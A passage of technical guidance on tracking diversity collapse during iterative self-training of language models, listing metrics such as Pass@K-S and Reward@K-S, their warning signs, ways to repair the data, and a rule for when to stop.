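The developer should record the following figures for the starting model and after every round, using the same prompts, temperature and number of samples each time. Zeng and colleagues proposed two of them. Pass@K-S is the share of problems for which K samples contain at least S different correct answers. Reward@K-S is the share of problems for which the reward model's S highest-ranked answers are all correct.

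| Figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of prompts with at least one kept answer, by difficulty | It falls for hard prompts that the starting model could sometimes solve |
| Share of kept answers that come from the easiest prompts | It keeps rising |
| Length of kept answers to hard prompts | It falls much faster than for easy prompts |
| Pass@1 and pass@k on new problems | Pass@k falls while pass@1 rises or stays level |
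| Pass@K-S, counting different methods where possible | It falls while pass@k stays level |
| Variety among an equal number of correct answers per prompt | It falls from one round to the next |
| Reward@K-S, if a reward model selects answers | It falls, so the kept answers are becoming less reliable |

Token entropy is not a reliable substitute for these figures. In the science tests by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but gained less from extra attempts.

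If only the hard prompts are disappearing, the developer can repair the data before the next round by giving the model hints, adding reference solutions or limiting the number of answers kept from easy prompts. If correct answers to the same prompt are becoming more alike, the developer should sample at temperature 1, keep every answer that scores above a threshold instead of only the best one, and mix in varied human answers.

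No study has established exact thresholds for stopping. A reasonable rule is to stop when pass@1 no longer improves by more than the measurement error, or when pass@k or the variety of correct answers falls for two rounds in a row despite these repairs, and then to return to the checkpoint from before the decline. If the model will only ever give one answer per question, training can continue as long as accuracy on new problems, including hard ones, keeps rising.
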